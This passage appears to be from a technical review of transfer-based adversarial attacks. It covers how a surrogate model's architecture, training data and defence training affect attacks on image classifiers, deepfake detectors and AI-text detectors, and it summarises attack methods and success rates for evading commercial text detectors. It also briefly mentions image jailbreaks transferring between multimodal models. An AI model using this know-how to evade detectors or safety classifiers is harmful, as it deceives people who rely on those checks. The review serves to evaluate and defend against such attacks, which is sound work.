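A test on GPTZero, a commercial detector, supports the same conclusion. The researchers didn't know its architecture or training data, but their attack succeeded on every passage they tried, using an average of 42.57 queries per passage with a limit of 200. A defender who allows that many queries probably gains little from keeping the model family secret. Limiting queries is likely to help more, at least against attacks that depend on them.

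How much a query limit can help depends on the attack. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) tested several query-based attacks on classifiers for spam, toxic language and similar material, allowing ten queries per passage. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on any of eight datasets. In the GREATER study, it succeeded 72.29% of the time but needed an average of 691 queries. The tasks differ, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but ten queries are far too few for an attack that normally needs hundreds.

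### How different were the surrogates?

RoBERTa-Large and XLM-RoBERTa-Base belong to the same family only loosely. Both are designed to process a whole passage at once, whereas GPT-2 works from left to right. But their developers pretrained them separately, RoBERTa on English and XLM-RoBERTa on about a hundred languages, so neither inherited the other's weights. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters and XLM-RoBERTa-Base about 279 million. RoBERTa even splits text into tokens the same way as GPT-2, while XLM-RoBERTa has its own multilingual vocabulary.

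The experiment therefore compared a distant relative of the target, RoBERTa-Large, with a somewhat more distant one, GPT-2. It did not include the obvious close relative, a surrogate that the attacker makes by fine-tuning a public copy of XLM-RoBERTa-Base, which would start from the same weights as the target. We can learn almost nothing about that case from a finding that RoBERTa-Large has no advantage over GPT-2.

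The two datasets were even closer to each other. Li and colleagues label M4 as coming from a different distribution, but *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), a paper by one of the contest's entrants, describes the SemEval data as "an extension of the M4 Dataset". A surrogate trained on M4 probably learned from much the same kind of text as the target, and possibly from some of the same passages. The comparison therefore can't show how well an attacker would do with unrelated data.

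The contest had more suitable material. According to the organisers' report, *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), the English training set came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, preprints and peer reviews. For the final test, the organisers switched to student essays and added passages by GPT-4, which had written none of the training text. A surrogate trained on essays would have shared much less with the target than one trained on M4.

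According to the organisers' report, most entrants outside the leading teams built their detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. An attacker who knew nothing about a particular detector might well pick one of these models because they are popular. So an evaluator who uses RoBERTa as a surrogate isn't necessarily giving the attacker inside information, even if the target comes from the same model family.

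### The missing no-query test

Li and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that relied on the surrogate for feedback instead of the target. It succeeded 69.11% of the time, compared with 96.58% for the version with queries. A 69% success rate leaves plenty of room for a better surrogate to raise it or a worse one to lower it. To support their conclusion, the researchers needed to repeat the four-way comparison under these conditions, but they didn't do so in the main paper or the appendices.

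The drop of 27 points is a rough measure of what the queries contributed. The paper doesn't give the share of words changed in the no-query attacks, so the two versions may have changed different amounts of text. It also doesn't mention retraining the ranking network without the detector's answers. If the network wasn't retrained, the "no-query" attacker still had help from a model related to the target, and an attacker without that help might do worse than 69%.

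The missing test would train the ranking network only on each surrogate's own gradients, fix the share of words to replace, and submit each finished passage to the target once. Attacking a second detector, built on GPT-2, would also help. RoBERTa-Large would then be more closely related to one target and GPT-2 to the other, so an evaluator could separate the effect of being related to the target from one surrogate simply being better.

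A test with success rates near 69% would need more than 500 passages. Such rates vary more from sample to sample than rates near 96%, so 500 passages would give an interval of about ±5.7 points. Narrowing it to ±2.4 would take roughly 2,850 passages, unless comparing results passage by passage made the estimate more precise.

The appendices contain a hint about what such a test might find. Li and colleagues attacked a detector made from GPT-2 and succeeded 74.25% of the time. They don't specify whether this attack used queries, but every rival method in the same comparison appears elsewhere in the paper as a no-query attack. If this one also used no queries, and RoBERTa-Large was the surrogate as usual, the attack did better on the GPT-2 detector than on XLM-RoBERTa, the surrogate's supposed relative. The GPT-2 detector may simply be easier to fool, since T-PGD, another no-query attack, also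 did better on it (70.46% against 62.40%). Only a comparison of surrogates on the same target would settle this.

### Other attacks on text detectors

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) comes closer to the missing test. Its method rewrites machine-written passages with guidance from one detector, the surrogate, and then tries them on others. The researchers used four surrogates. They set each target's threshold to flag 1% of human-written passages and measured the share of machine-written passages it caught. The figures below are average relative falls in that detection rate.

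| Guiding detector | Average fall in detection |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary paraphrasing) | 30.27% |
| OpenAI-RoBERTa-Base | 80.75% |
| MAGE | 84.94% |
| RADAR | 86.89% |
| OpenAI-RoBERTa-Large | 87.88% |

All four surrogates helped a great deal, and the gap between the best and the worst was about seven points. The best and worst were a larger and a smaller version of the same detector, so two surrogates from one family differed more than surrogates from different families did. An evaluator who compared the smaller version with RADAR could easily mistake a difference in quality for an effect of family. However, these averages cover all the targets, so they could hide an advantage that a surrogate has against targets from its own family.

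*StealthRL* (2026) trained a rewriting model against some detectors and tested it on two others, Binoculars and MAGE. At a threshold that flags 1% of human passages, Binoculars caught 0.2% of the rewritten passages, no more than the training detectors did, while MAGE caught 8.9%. Binoculars may have more in common with the training detectors, or MAGE may be harder to evade. *StealthRL* reports that MAGE was the most robust detector tested and makes no claim about detector families in general.

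*AuthorMist* (2025) varied the detector used in training and found that the choice mattered. A rewriting model trained against Originality.ai, a commercial detector, had the best overall result, with an average success rate of 95.17% across all the detectors tested. But developers of commercial detectors rarely publish their designs or training data, so outsiders can't tell which detectors are related. A strong result may mean that training against one detector helps evade detectors in general, even if that detector has no special connection to any particular target.

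Attacks on text can overfit to their surrogate, as the repeated image attack did. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a rewriting model that greatly lowered the confidence of the detector used to train it. Much of that advantage disappeared in the competition's official evaluation, which used classifiers the model had not been trained against. The team suspects the model had learned to exploit quirks of its surrogate. An evaluator who measured success only on the surrogate would have missed the drop.

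Meng and colleagues studied attackers with different levels of access. In one test, the attacker used 2,000 queries to train a surrogate on the target's labels, and the attack was about 90% as effective as one with white-box access. An attacker with no access to the target, who trained a surrogate on similar data, also came close to the white-box result. Training data like the target's may be useful to an attacker even without queries. But Meng and colleagues assume that attackers can usually find out the target's architecture and match it, so they report no results for an unrelated surrogate, which is needed to measure a leak.

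They also attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, using RoBERTa surrogates trained on each detector's answers. Indirect evidence suggested that RoBERTa suited Sapling, but they couldn't identify a matching model for Scribbr. The attacks still succeeded more often on Scribbr (78.5% and 65.8% on two datasets) than on Sapling (44.8% and 57.8%). This fits the pattern in GREATER, where information from a detector's answers may have made up for differences between surrogates, but it doesn't prove that architecture is unimportant, because the targets differ.

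A no-query attack can also succeed with a clearly unrelated surrogate. Na and colleagues attacked classifiers based on BERT using a surrogate based on a different language model, GPT-2, and trained on a different dataset for the same task. The attack rewrote the second half of each passage and had one try. It succeeded 54.6% of the time on one dataset of sensitive business information but only 0.7% on one spam dataset. They didn't try a related surrogate, but the first dataset would be a good place to test one. On the spam dataset, failure with a related surrogate would reveal little, because the classifier might resist this kind of attack from any surrogate.

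## Choosing surrogates by architecture

An attacker who learns that a target is a ResNet-50 can train their own ResNet-50. The two models will share an architecture but have different weights, because training starts from random values. The question is how much the shared architecture improves the attacks.

Early evidence suggested that surrogates work much better when they share the target's architecture family. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven architecture families. They tested attacks built on each model against all the others, for a total of 306 pairs. With an iterative gradient-sign attack, transfer was close to 100% between versions of DenseNet, ResNet or VGG that differed only in depth. Transfer to other designs was often much worse. The researchers also suggested identifying a hidden model's architecture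 by sending it attacks built on different designs and seeing which succeed. If this works, a developer can't rely on keeping the architecture secret from anyone with query access.

But Su and colleagues also found exceptions. Attacks built on the two VGG networks worked well on all the other models, whatever their design. Transfer also sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. Attacks from VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but attacks from Inception-v2 did much less well on VGG. How closely two models are related doesn't depend on which one is the surrogate, so it can't explain this difference.

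The near-100% figures also come from a generous perturbation limit of 0.3, which is nearly five times 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, attacks still transferred better between models of the same design than between models of different designs. The models took images of different sizes, so the researchers had to crop some attacked images and add white borders to others, which may have weakened some attacks between families for reasons unrelated to design.

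### Within and across families

Awad and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Defense That Attacks*. They collected an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 architectures, including DenseNets, ResNets, EfficientNets, MobileNets and vision transformers. Testing every pairing of the 72 models would have taken too much computation, so they tested 128 pairs. The surrogates were small versions of four designs and the targets were large versions of eight, and both groups included ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each design.

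Their attack, called momentum integrated gradients, doesn't rely on the gradient at the picture alone. At each step it averages gradients over 20 copies of the picture that brighten gradually from near black to normal. The perturbation limit was 16/255, the test set had 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the attacker made no queries. The researchers recorded how accurate the target remained, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. These are the results for ordinary models where the target had a relative among the surrogates:

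| Target | No attack | DenseNet121 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 74.80% | 8.45% | 15.05% | 27.00% | 34.25% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.20% | 26.00% | 14.35% | 37.70% | 41.80% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.05% | 18.60% | 5.35% | 21.30% | 26.25% |
| ViT-Base | 83.80% | 53.05% | 43.85% | 60.35% | 33.90% |

For three of the four targets, the best surrogate was the one from the same family. The exception was MobileNetV3, which EfficientNet-B0 attacked far more successfully than MobileNetV2 did. Awad and colleagues point out that MobileNetV3 borrows parts of its design from EfficientNet. An evaluator who grouped these models by name would therefore have classed EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3's closest relative, as unrelated to it.

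EfficientNet-B0 also did well against unrelated targets, so some of its success must come from being a good surrogate in general. We can separate this from the effect of shared design by comparing two surrogates on a target from each one's family. DenseNet121 beat EfficientNet-B0 by 6.60 points on DenseNet201 and lost to it by 11.65 points on EfficientNet-B7. If EfficientNet-B0 is stronger overall by a fixed amount, that amount shrinks the first gap and widens the second equally, so averaging the gaps cancels it out. The average attributes about 9.1 points to the shared design.

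Repeating the calculation for every pair of surrogates gives 4 to 9 points when both are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. It gives 16 to 22 points when one is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. A shared design therefore helped most when the alternative was a fundamentally different kind of network.

The same pattern appears when we average the results for all the pairs:

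| Surrogate | Target | Pairs | Accuracy, both ordinary | Accuracy, both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 21 | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 3 | 52.4% | 19.3% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 7 | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| Transformer | Transformer | 1 | 33.9% | 6.9% |

The bottom row comes from only one pair of models. (For the adversarially trained transformers, Awad and colleagues give 11.95% in their text but 6.90% in their detailed results.) Adversarial training also used a different optimiser, training schedule and image preprocessing for the transformers than for the other networks, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may be due to these choices.

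### Adversarially trained surrogates

The main finding of *Defense That Attacks* is that adversarially trained models make better surrogates. Averaged over all designs, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates reduced ordinary targets to 26.58% accuracy, compared with 32.88% for attacks from ordinary surrogates. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 13.16% and 48.09%.

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models are particularly vulnerable to attacks built on other adversarially trained models, but this depends partly on how one measures the loss of accuracy. Without any attack, the adversarially trained targets averaged 64.3% accuracy and the ordinary ones 78.3%. Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered both averages by 51 or 52 percentage points, which was 80% of the original accuracy for the adversarially trained targets and 66% for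 the ordinary ones.

To explain why these surrogates work so well, the researchers mapped which pixels influenced each model's answer. On their example image of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Other models probably use the head and legs too, so an attack on those features should transfer. This explanation is plausible, but a few example maps can't establish that relying on shared features causes the better transfer.

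Against ordinary targets, the adversarially trained surrogate beat its ordinary counterpart in 27 of 32 pairings. The five exceptions are more relevant to measuring a leak, since three of them paired a surrogate and target from the same family: the DenseNets, the EfficientNets and the transformers. Robust surrogates therefore seem most useful to an attacker who doesn't know the target's design.

A surrogate's training can even make up for not knowing the target's architecture. Among ordinarily trained surrogates, ViT-Tiny was the best against ViT-Base by about 10 points. But an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 brought ViT-Base down to 29.65%, lower than either version of ViT-Tiny did. To test whether a real outsider would benefit from learning the architecture, an evaluator should therefore include the best unrelated surrogate the outsider could get, even if its training differs from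 the related one's.

### Stronger attacks narrow the gap

How much architecture matters also depends on the attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks and four transformers using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a limit of 16/255. Average success rates for four of the attacks are below.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Gap |
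|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated attack | 29.3% | 12.3% | 16.9 points |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 26.7 points |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 12.1 points |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 3.9 points |

MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. An outsider with OPS and a convolutional surrogate would gain little from knowing that the target was a transformer, at least at this perturbation size.

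These gaps aren't leaks, because only the targets change and the surrogate stays the same. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the TGR attack succeeded 68.9% of the time on convolutional networks and 68.5% on other transformers, so there was no sign of a family advantage. The ATA attack succeeded 51.1% of the time on convolutional networks and only 12.5% on other transformers, even though it was designed for transformers. Wang and colleagues used different attacks for the two surrogates, so we can't cancel out the differences between targets as we did above.

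Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same seven attacks from several surrogates in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, so the surrogates can be compared on one target. Against ResNet-101, every attack succeeded at least 97.9% of the time from ResNet-50, while success rates from the unrelated Inception-v3 ranged from 59.7% to 87.7%. The same-family advantage was between 12 and 39 percentage points, depending on the attack, and was smallest for the attack that worked best from Inception-v3.

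The result for the Inception family was very different. Against Inception-v4, replacing ResNet-50 with Inception-v3 changed the success rate by −6 to +11 points, depending on the attack. One likely reason is that ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 stack the same kind of block to different depths, while Inception-v4 is a substantial redesign of the earlier architecture.

### A direct test of knowing the design

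So far the surrogates were whatever models the researchers had available. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, asked what an attacker gains by discovering the target's hidden architecture. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics processor's power cable while the processor ran a neural network. Different operations draw different amounts of power, so they could use the magnetic signal to reconstruct the sequence of layers and estimate each layer's settings.

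They then trained a surrogate with the recovered design on CIFAR-10 and attacked the original using PGD, with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 5,000 attempts per target. For comparison, they trained surrogates with the exact design and with other designs. They call the exact-design models "white-box surrogates", but the attacker never had the target's weights. The table gives success rates, with those for the recovered designs averaged over four graphics processor models.

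| Target | Recovered design | Exact design, retrained | Best surrogate from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 57.5% |
| VGG-11 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| AlexNet | 61.1% | 62.7% | 40.0% |

The recovered designs did about as well as the exact ones, so small mistakes in the reconstruction didn't weaken the attack much. The exact design outperformed the best surrogate from another family by 24 to 35 points for the ResNets, 23 for AlexNet and 6 for VGG-11.

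For VGG-16, using a surrogate with the same architecture was a disadvantage of 12 points. All three ResNets attacked VGG-16 more successfully (83% to 87%) than a separately trained VGG-16 did. Su and colleagues found almost the reverse on ImageNet, where VGG networks were the best surrogates. How well an architecture transfers evidently doesn't carry over from one dataset and attack to another.

For the ResNets, knowing the family helped an attacker nearly as much as knowing the exact model. Against ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 surrogate succeeded 97.2% of the time, half a percentage point less than another ResNet-18. Depth mattered more against ResNet-101, where a surrogate of the same depth beat the best of the other ResNets by about 11 points.

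A poor comparison model can also badly distort the measured leak. Attacks built on AlexNet fooled the other networks only about 10% to 12% of the time. AlexNet was a weaker classifier, with about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with around 90% for the others. A tester who chose AlexNet as the unrelated surrogate for ResNet-18 would report a leak of 88 points, while one who chose VGG-16 would report 24.

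Maia and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits with four less common networks. One of them, a convolutional network, was fooled 88% of the time by attacks built on a surrogate of the same design. Attacks built on each of the other three designs fooled it less than 24% of the time, even though one of those designs was also convolutional. Keeping a design secret may therefore protect an unusual network more than a standard one, though a single case is weak evidence. In both experiments the attacker also had the target's training data, so an attacker who knew the design but lacked the data might gain less.

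### The same design with a different random start

Even two networks with the same design, data and training method will differ, because training starts from random weights. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured how much this matters by training 102 VGG-19 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. They used two as surrogates and 100 as targets.

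They used each surrogate to build 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 photographs. They paired each example from the first surrogate with one from the second, made from the same photograph with the same attack settings. They then checked whether both examples in a pair fooled a target or both failed. They call the share of pairs with matching results the surrogate agreement.

| | Any wrong answer | The same wrong answer as the surrogate |
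|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all examples | 80% | 82% |
| Agreement after removing examples that fooled no target | 27% | 14% |

The first row looks reassuring, but most of that agreement comes from examples that failed everywhere. If a share u of the matched examples fooled no target from either surrogate, they agree perfectly, and the rest agree 27% of the time:

u + (1 − u) × 0.27 = 0.80

This gives u ≈ 0.73, so about three-quarters of the examples never worked. For the others, success usually depended on which of two nearly identical surrogates the attacker happened to train.

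The attack makes this more likely because it finds examples that lie only just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where its classification changes. A slightly different boundary in the target is enough to make these examples fail. A stronger perturbation that moved images well past the boundary would depend less on the boundary's exact position.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks are a poor tool for someone who must not fail, such as a person trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system. That is reasonable for single attempts, but a leak is a difference between average success rates. Two surrogates could each fool a target on 30 photographs out of 100, with only ten in common. They would agree poorly, but neither would have an advantage. With only two surrogates, we also can't estimate how much the average rate varies from one random start to another.

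In an earlier run with one surrogate, the average example fooled 36% of the targets. Success depended heavily on the photograph. The standard deviation of transfer rates was 0.45 across all examples, but only 0.19 among examples made from the same photograph. One perturbation of each of 100 photographs is therefore far more useful than 100 perturbations of one photograph. Even 100 photographs may be too few. In the two-surrogate run, about 73% of the examples fooled no targets, so the average transfer rate could be at most about 27%. The new draw of photographs or surrogates probably changed the rate a lot.

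In another of their experiments, the surrogate was a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Attacks built using it fooled 100 networks of the same design 8% of the time on average. They fooled 100 random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the time. The random forests were presumably just much easier to fool.

### Different insides, same behaviour

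*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks whose weights have nothing in common. Two networks can compute exactly the same function while representing the input differently inside. The same change to the input then affects both networks' outputs in the same way, but the same change to their internal values (the activations) usually doesn't.

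Their proof uses a simple network. It turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and combines them using a list of weights, w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, including an attacked one, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is generally different.

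In the simplest case, two networks each have two internal numbers. The first network outputs its first number. The second stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs its second. Their outputs are always the same, but adding 1 to each network's first number changes only the first network's output.

For larger networks, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest internal attack of a given length on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and the average size of the ratio, ignoring its sign, is

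E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With 512 internal numbers, the attack typically keeps only about 3.5% of its effect. With the sign included, the average effect is zero, because the perturbation pushes the second network the wrong way half the time.

The researchers then tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. Perturbations applied to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they hadn't attacked. Perturbations applied to the activations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, and attacking up to seven networks at once didn't help them transfer. Activation perturbations at the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations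 hadn't diverged much there.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. They also used large perturbation limits, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about four times 16/255. The large limits probably explain why input attacks between networks of the same design succeeded much more consistently in their experiments than in Katzir and Elovici's. Gupta and colleagues suggest the same distinction explains why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models that read both images and text.

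Evaluators should compare models by how they respond to inputs. The two networks in the proof have identical input gradients, so their gradient agreement is exactly 1, but someone who compared their internal numbers one by one could easily conclude that the networks were unrelated.

### How many architectures and seeds to test

The number of architectures an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A developer concerned about one deployed model needs to test only that target, but with several surrogates. A sensible minimum is one relative and three unrelated designs of similar quality, with at least one convolutional network and one transformer among the unrelated designs. The evaluator should report the leak relative to both the average and the best unrelated surrogate. With only one unrelated design, choosing AlexNet or VGG-16 could change the result by 64 points, as it did for ResNet-18.

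Testing a general claim about architecture also requires many targets. In Maia and colleagues' results, a surrogate with the target's exact design beats the best surrogate from another family by an average of 17.8 points over the six targets, with a standard deviation also of about 17.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 36 points, so six targets are too few to establish even an average advantage. If other targets vary as much, narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 15 targets, and ±5 would take about 50. The targets should also come from many families, since three ResNets are likely to produce similar results.

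Seeds are harder to plan for, because none of these studies measured how much the average success rate varies when only the seed changes. The closest evidence is from Maia and colleagues, who trained four surrogates for each target, one from each graphics processor's signal. The four success rates ranged from 90.9% to 93.7% against ResNet-34 and from 55.2% to 77.4% against VGG-16. Sampling error from 5,000 attempts would be little more than one point, much less than the VGG-16 spread. Some of that spread may come from mistakes in recovering the design, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of the seed.

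If s is the standard deviation between seeds and the evaluator trains n surrogates of each design, the 95% interval for the leak is approximately

±t × s × √(2/n)

where t is about 2.3 for five seeds per design and 2.1 for ten. With the spread seen for ResNet-34 (s ≈ 1.3), five seeds per design give an interval of about ±2 points. With the spread seen for VGG-16 (s ≈ 9.8), five seeds give ±14 points and ten give ±9. Five seeds per design is a reasonable start, and the evaluator can then use the measured spread to work out how many more to train.

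## Choosing surrogates by training data and defence training

In most of the architecture tests, the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target. An outside attacker often has to collect their own training data and may not know whether the developer used adversarial training. A difference between surrogate and target in either respect can weaken an attack. The evidence is better for defence training than for training data, because few studies have changed only the surrogate's training data.

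### Eight combinations of data, architecture and class balance

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers by what their surrogate has in common with the target. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. Balance is the share of training examples in each class, and it differs if, for example, a developer trains a spam filter on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages but the attacker's collection is mostly ordinary ones. Each of the three properties can match or differ, which gives eight cases.

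| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

The researchers set three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 photographs through Bing and 10,000 through Google, and trained 24 networks covering both sources, three architectures and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80. Every network served as both surrogate and target, which made 576 pairings per task for each of seven attacks.

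Alecci and colleagues chart the success rates for the eight cases but don't list the numbers. They report that attacks did better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the surrogate and target share an architecture, and often failed almost completely in the other cases. In C5 and C6 the surrogate was trained on pictures from the other search engine, so matching the target's architecture helped the attacker more than matching its training data. The strongest attack, TIFGSM, came close to 100% success in four of the eight cases on the men-or-women task.

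This probably understates the importance of data. The researchers fine-tuned existing networks, so two models with the same architecture may well have started from the same public weights, and some of the apparent effect of architecture may reflect those shared weights. They also removed duplicate photographs within each collection but don't mention removing those that both search engines returned, so the "different" datasets may have overlapped.

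C1 is also misleading as a baseline. Only the target itself matches the target in all three ways, so C1 is white-box access. To estimate the value of sharing a data source, an evaluator should compare C2 with C6, C3 with C7, or C4 with C8, since only the data source changes within each pair.

Alecci and colleagues tested data sources by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. On the men-or-women task, attacks on the Google-trained networks worked better, but those networks were also less accurate. The test shows that some targets were easier to fool, but it doesn't show that sharing data helps.

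The perturbations were also large. The researchers tuned each attack to fool the attacker's own model as often as possible while keeping the images' average structural similarity at 0.4 or higher, where 1 means identical. They searched up to a per-pixel limit of 0.3, nearly five times 16/255, and different surrogates could end up with different limits. They also tried simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These edits beat the surrogate-based attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly where the architectures differed, so in those comparisons the attacks gained little from their surrogates.

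Class balance strongly affected which images an attacker could disguise. When the target was trained on a 20/80 mix of two classes, attacks on images from the rarer class worked whatever the surrogate's class balance, but making an image from the common class pass for the rarer one was extremely hard. Evaluators should therefore report success separately for each class, especially for spam or malware filters, where the classes are rarely equal in size.

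### A second dataset that changes only the attacked images

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied this scheme to five detectors of faked faces. They kept the class balance fixed, which left C1, C3, C5 and C7. They used three attacks: PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and FPBA, which alters both the pixels and the image's frequency patterns. The perturbation limit was 9/255.

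| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3 | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5 | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7 | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

The researchers describe C5 and C7 as cases where the attacker and defender have different datasets. They conclude that attackers "do not require access to the defender's data distribution". But all five detectors were trained on one dataset, FaceForensics++. The researchers used the second dataset, Celeb-DF, only for the images they attacked. In C5 the attacker uses the target's own gradients on unfamiliar images, and in C7 the attacker uses another detector with the same training data. Neither case shows how much less effective an attack is when the surrogate is trained on different data.

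The white-box attack's success rate fell oddly far, from 99.6% to 65.1%, when only the pictures were new, and Serrano and colleagues don't explain why. The detectors were also much worse at judging unaltered Celeb-DF images. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking of fakes above real faces, their average fell from 95.4 to 79.8. The drop in attack success may therefore depend on how the experiment treated images that a detector had already misjudged. To test the effect of training data, the researchers would need to train a second set of the same detectors on Celeb-DF and use those as surrogates.

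### Changing what the surrogate learns from

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the surrogate's architecture fixed and changed its training data with standard augmentation methods. Cutout blanks out part of each image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Label smoothing leaves the images unchanged but replaces a label such as "cat" with, say, 90% cat and a small share for every other class.

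The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a limit of 4/255, averaged over four targets.

| Surrogate's training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.2% |
| Light cutout | 52.6% |
| Light label smoothing | 34.7% |
| Heavy mixup | 19.1% |
| Heavy cutmix | 13.1% |

Gradient agreement with the targets also fell, most of all with methods that changed the labels. The augmentations that produced the most accurate surrogates led to the weakest attacks, so poor classification wasn't the reason. Each figure covers three surrogates trained from different random seeds. For unaltered data, the reported error bars were about 2 to 3 points for each target, so seed differences can't explain a gap of 42 points.

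The experiment shows that training data can matter a great deal when the architecture is fixed. It does not show how much an outsider would lose by using their own photographs, because cutmix pictures are made deliberately and an ordinary photo collection would not contain them. The earlier comparison of text detectors had the opposite problem, because its two collections were probably too similar.

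In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered an influential explanation for the role of data. They argued that images contain patterns that help to predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. Suppose the cat photographs in a dataset have a slightly finer texture than the dog photographs. A classifier can improve its accuracy by relying on that texture, even if no person would notice it. An attacker can then alter the texture without visibly altering the cat, and this can fool any model that relies on it.

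To test the idea, they perturbed training images until a classifier mistook them for another class, then relabelled each image with the mistaken class. The new dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it still recognised ordinary images much better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

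If this explanation is right, a surrogate needs training data with the same fragile patterns as the target's, but not necessarily the same pictures or labels. Alecci and colleagues mention earlier work in which perturbations developed on paintings, cartoons or medical images also fooled ImageNet classifiers. So a surrogate that shares no labels with the target could still help an attacker. A better test would vary how closely the surrogate's training data matches the target's, with one surrogate trained on the target's own data, one on a fresh sample from the same source, and one on data that someone else collected for the same task. The datasets should have the same size and class balance.

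### When the defender has practised against the surrogate

Defence training can make a related surrogate worse than an unrelated one. Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial images, then attacked them with adversarial images made on the original, undefended detectors. The table gives average success rates for the three attacks on FaceForensics++ images.

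| Adversarial examples used in training | Attack from the same architecture | Attack from other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% |
| PGD, built on the same architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% |
| All three attacks, built on the same architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% |
| All three attacks, built on all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% |

In the third row, an attacker using an undefended model of the target's own architecture does 19 points worse than one using a different architecture, because the target has learned to resist exactly the attacks that surrogate produces. A developer who tested only with the same-architecture surrogate would report a success rate of 1.1% and miss most of the risk.

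Adding examples from all five architectures to the training nearly closed the gap. But it didn't help on Celeb-DF images, where attacks succeeded about 57% of the time, slightly more than before. The researchers didn't build new attacks on the defended detectors, so these tests don't cover an attacker who gives their surrogate the same defence training.

### The same architecture with a different defence

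Wang and colleagues tested surrogates with and without defence training in their study of shared vulnerabilities. They used 500 photographs that every model classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rates of PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255 against one target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

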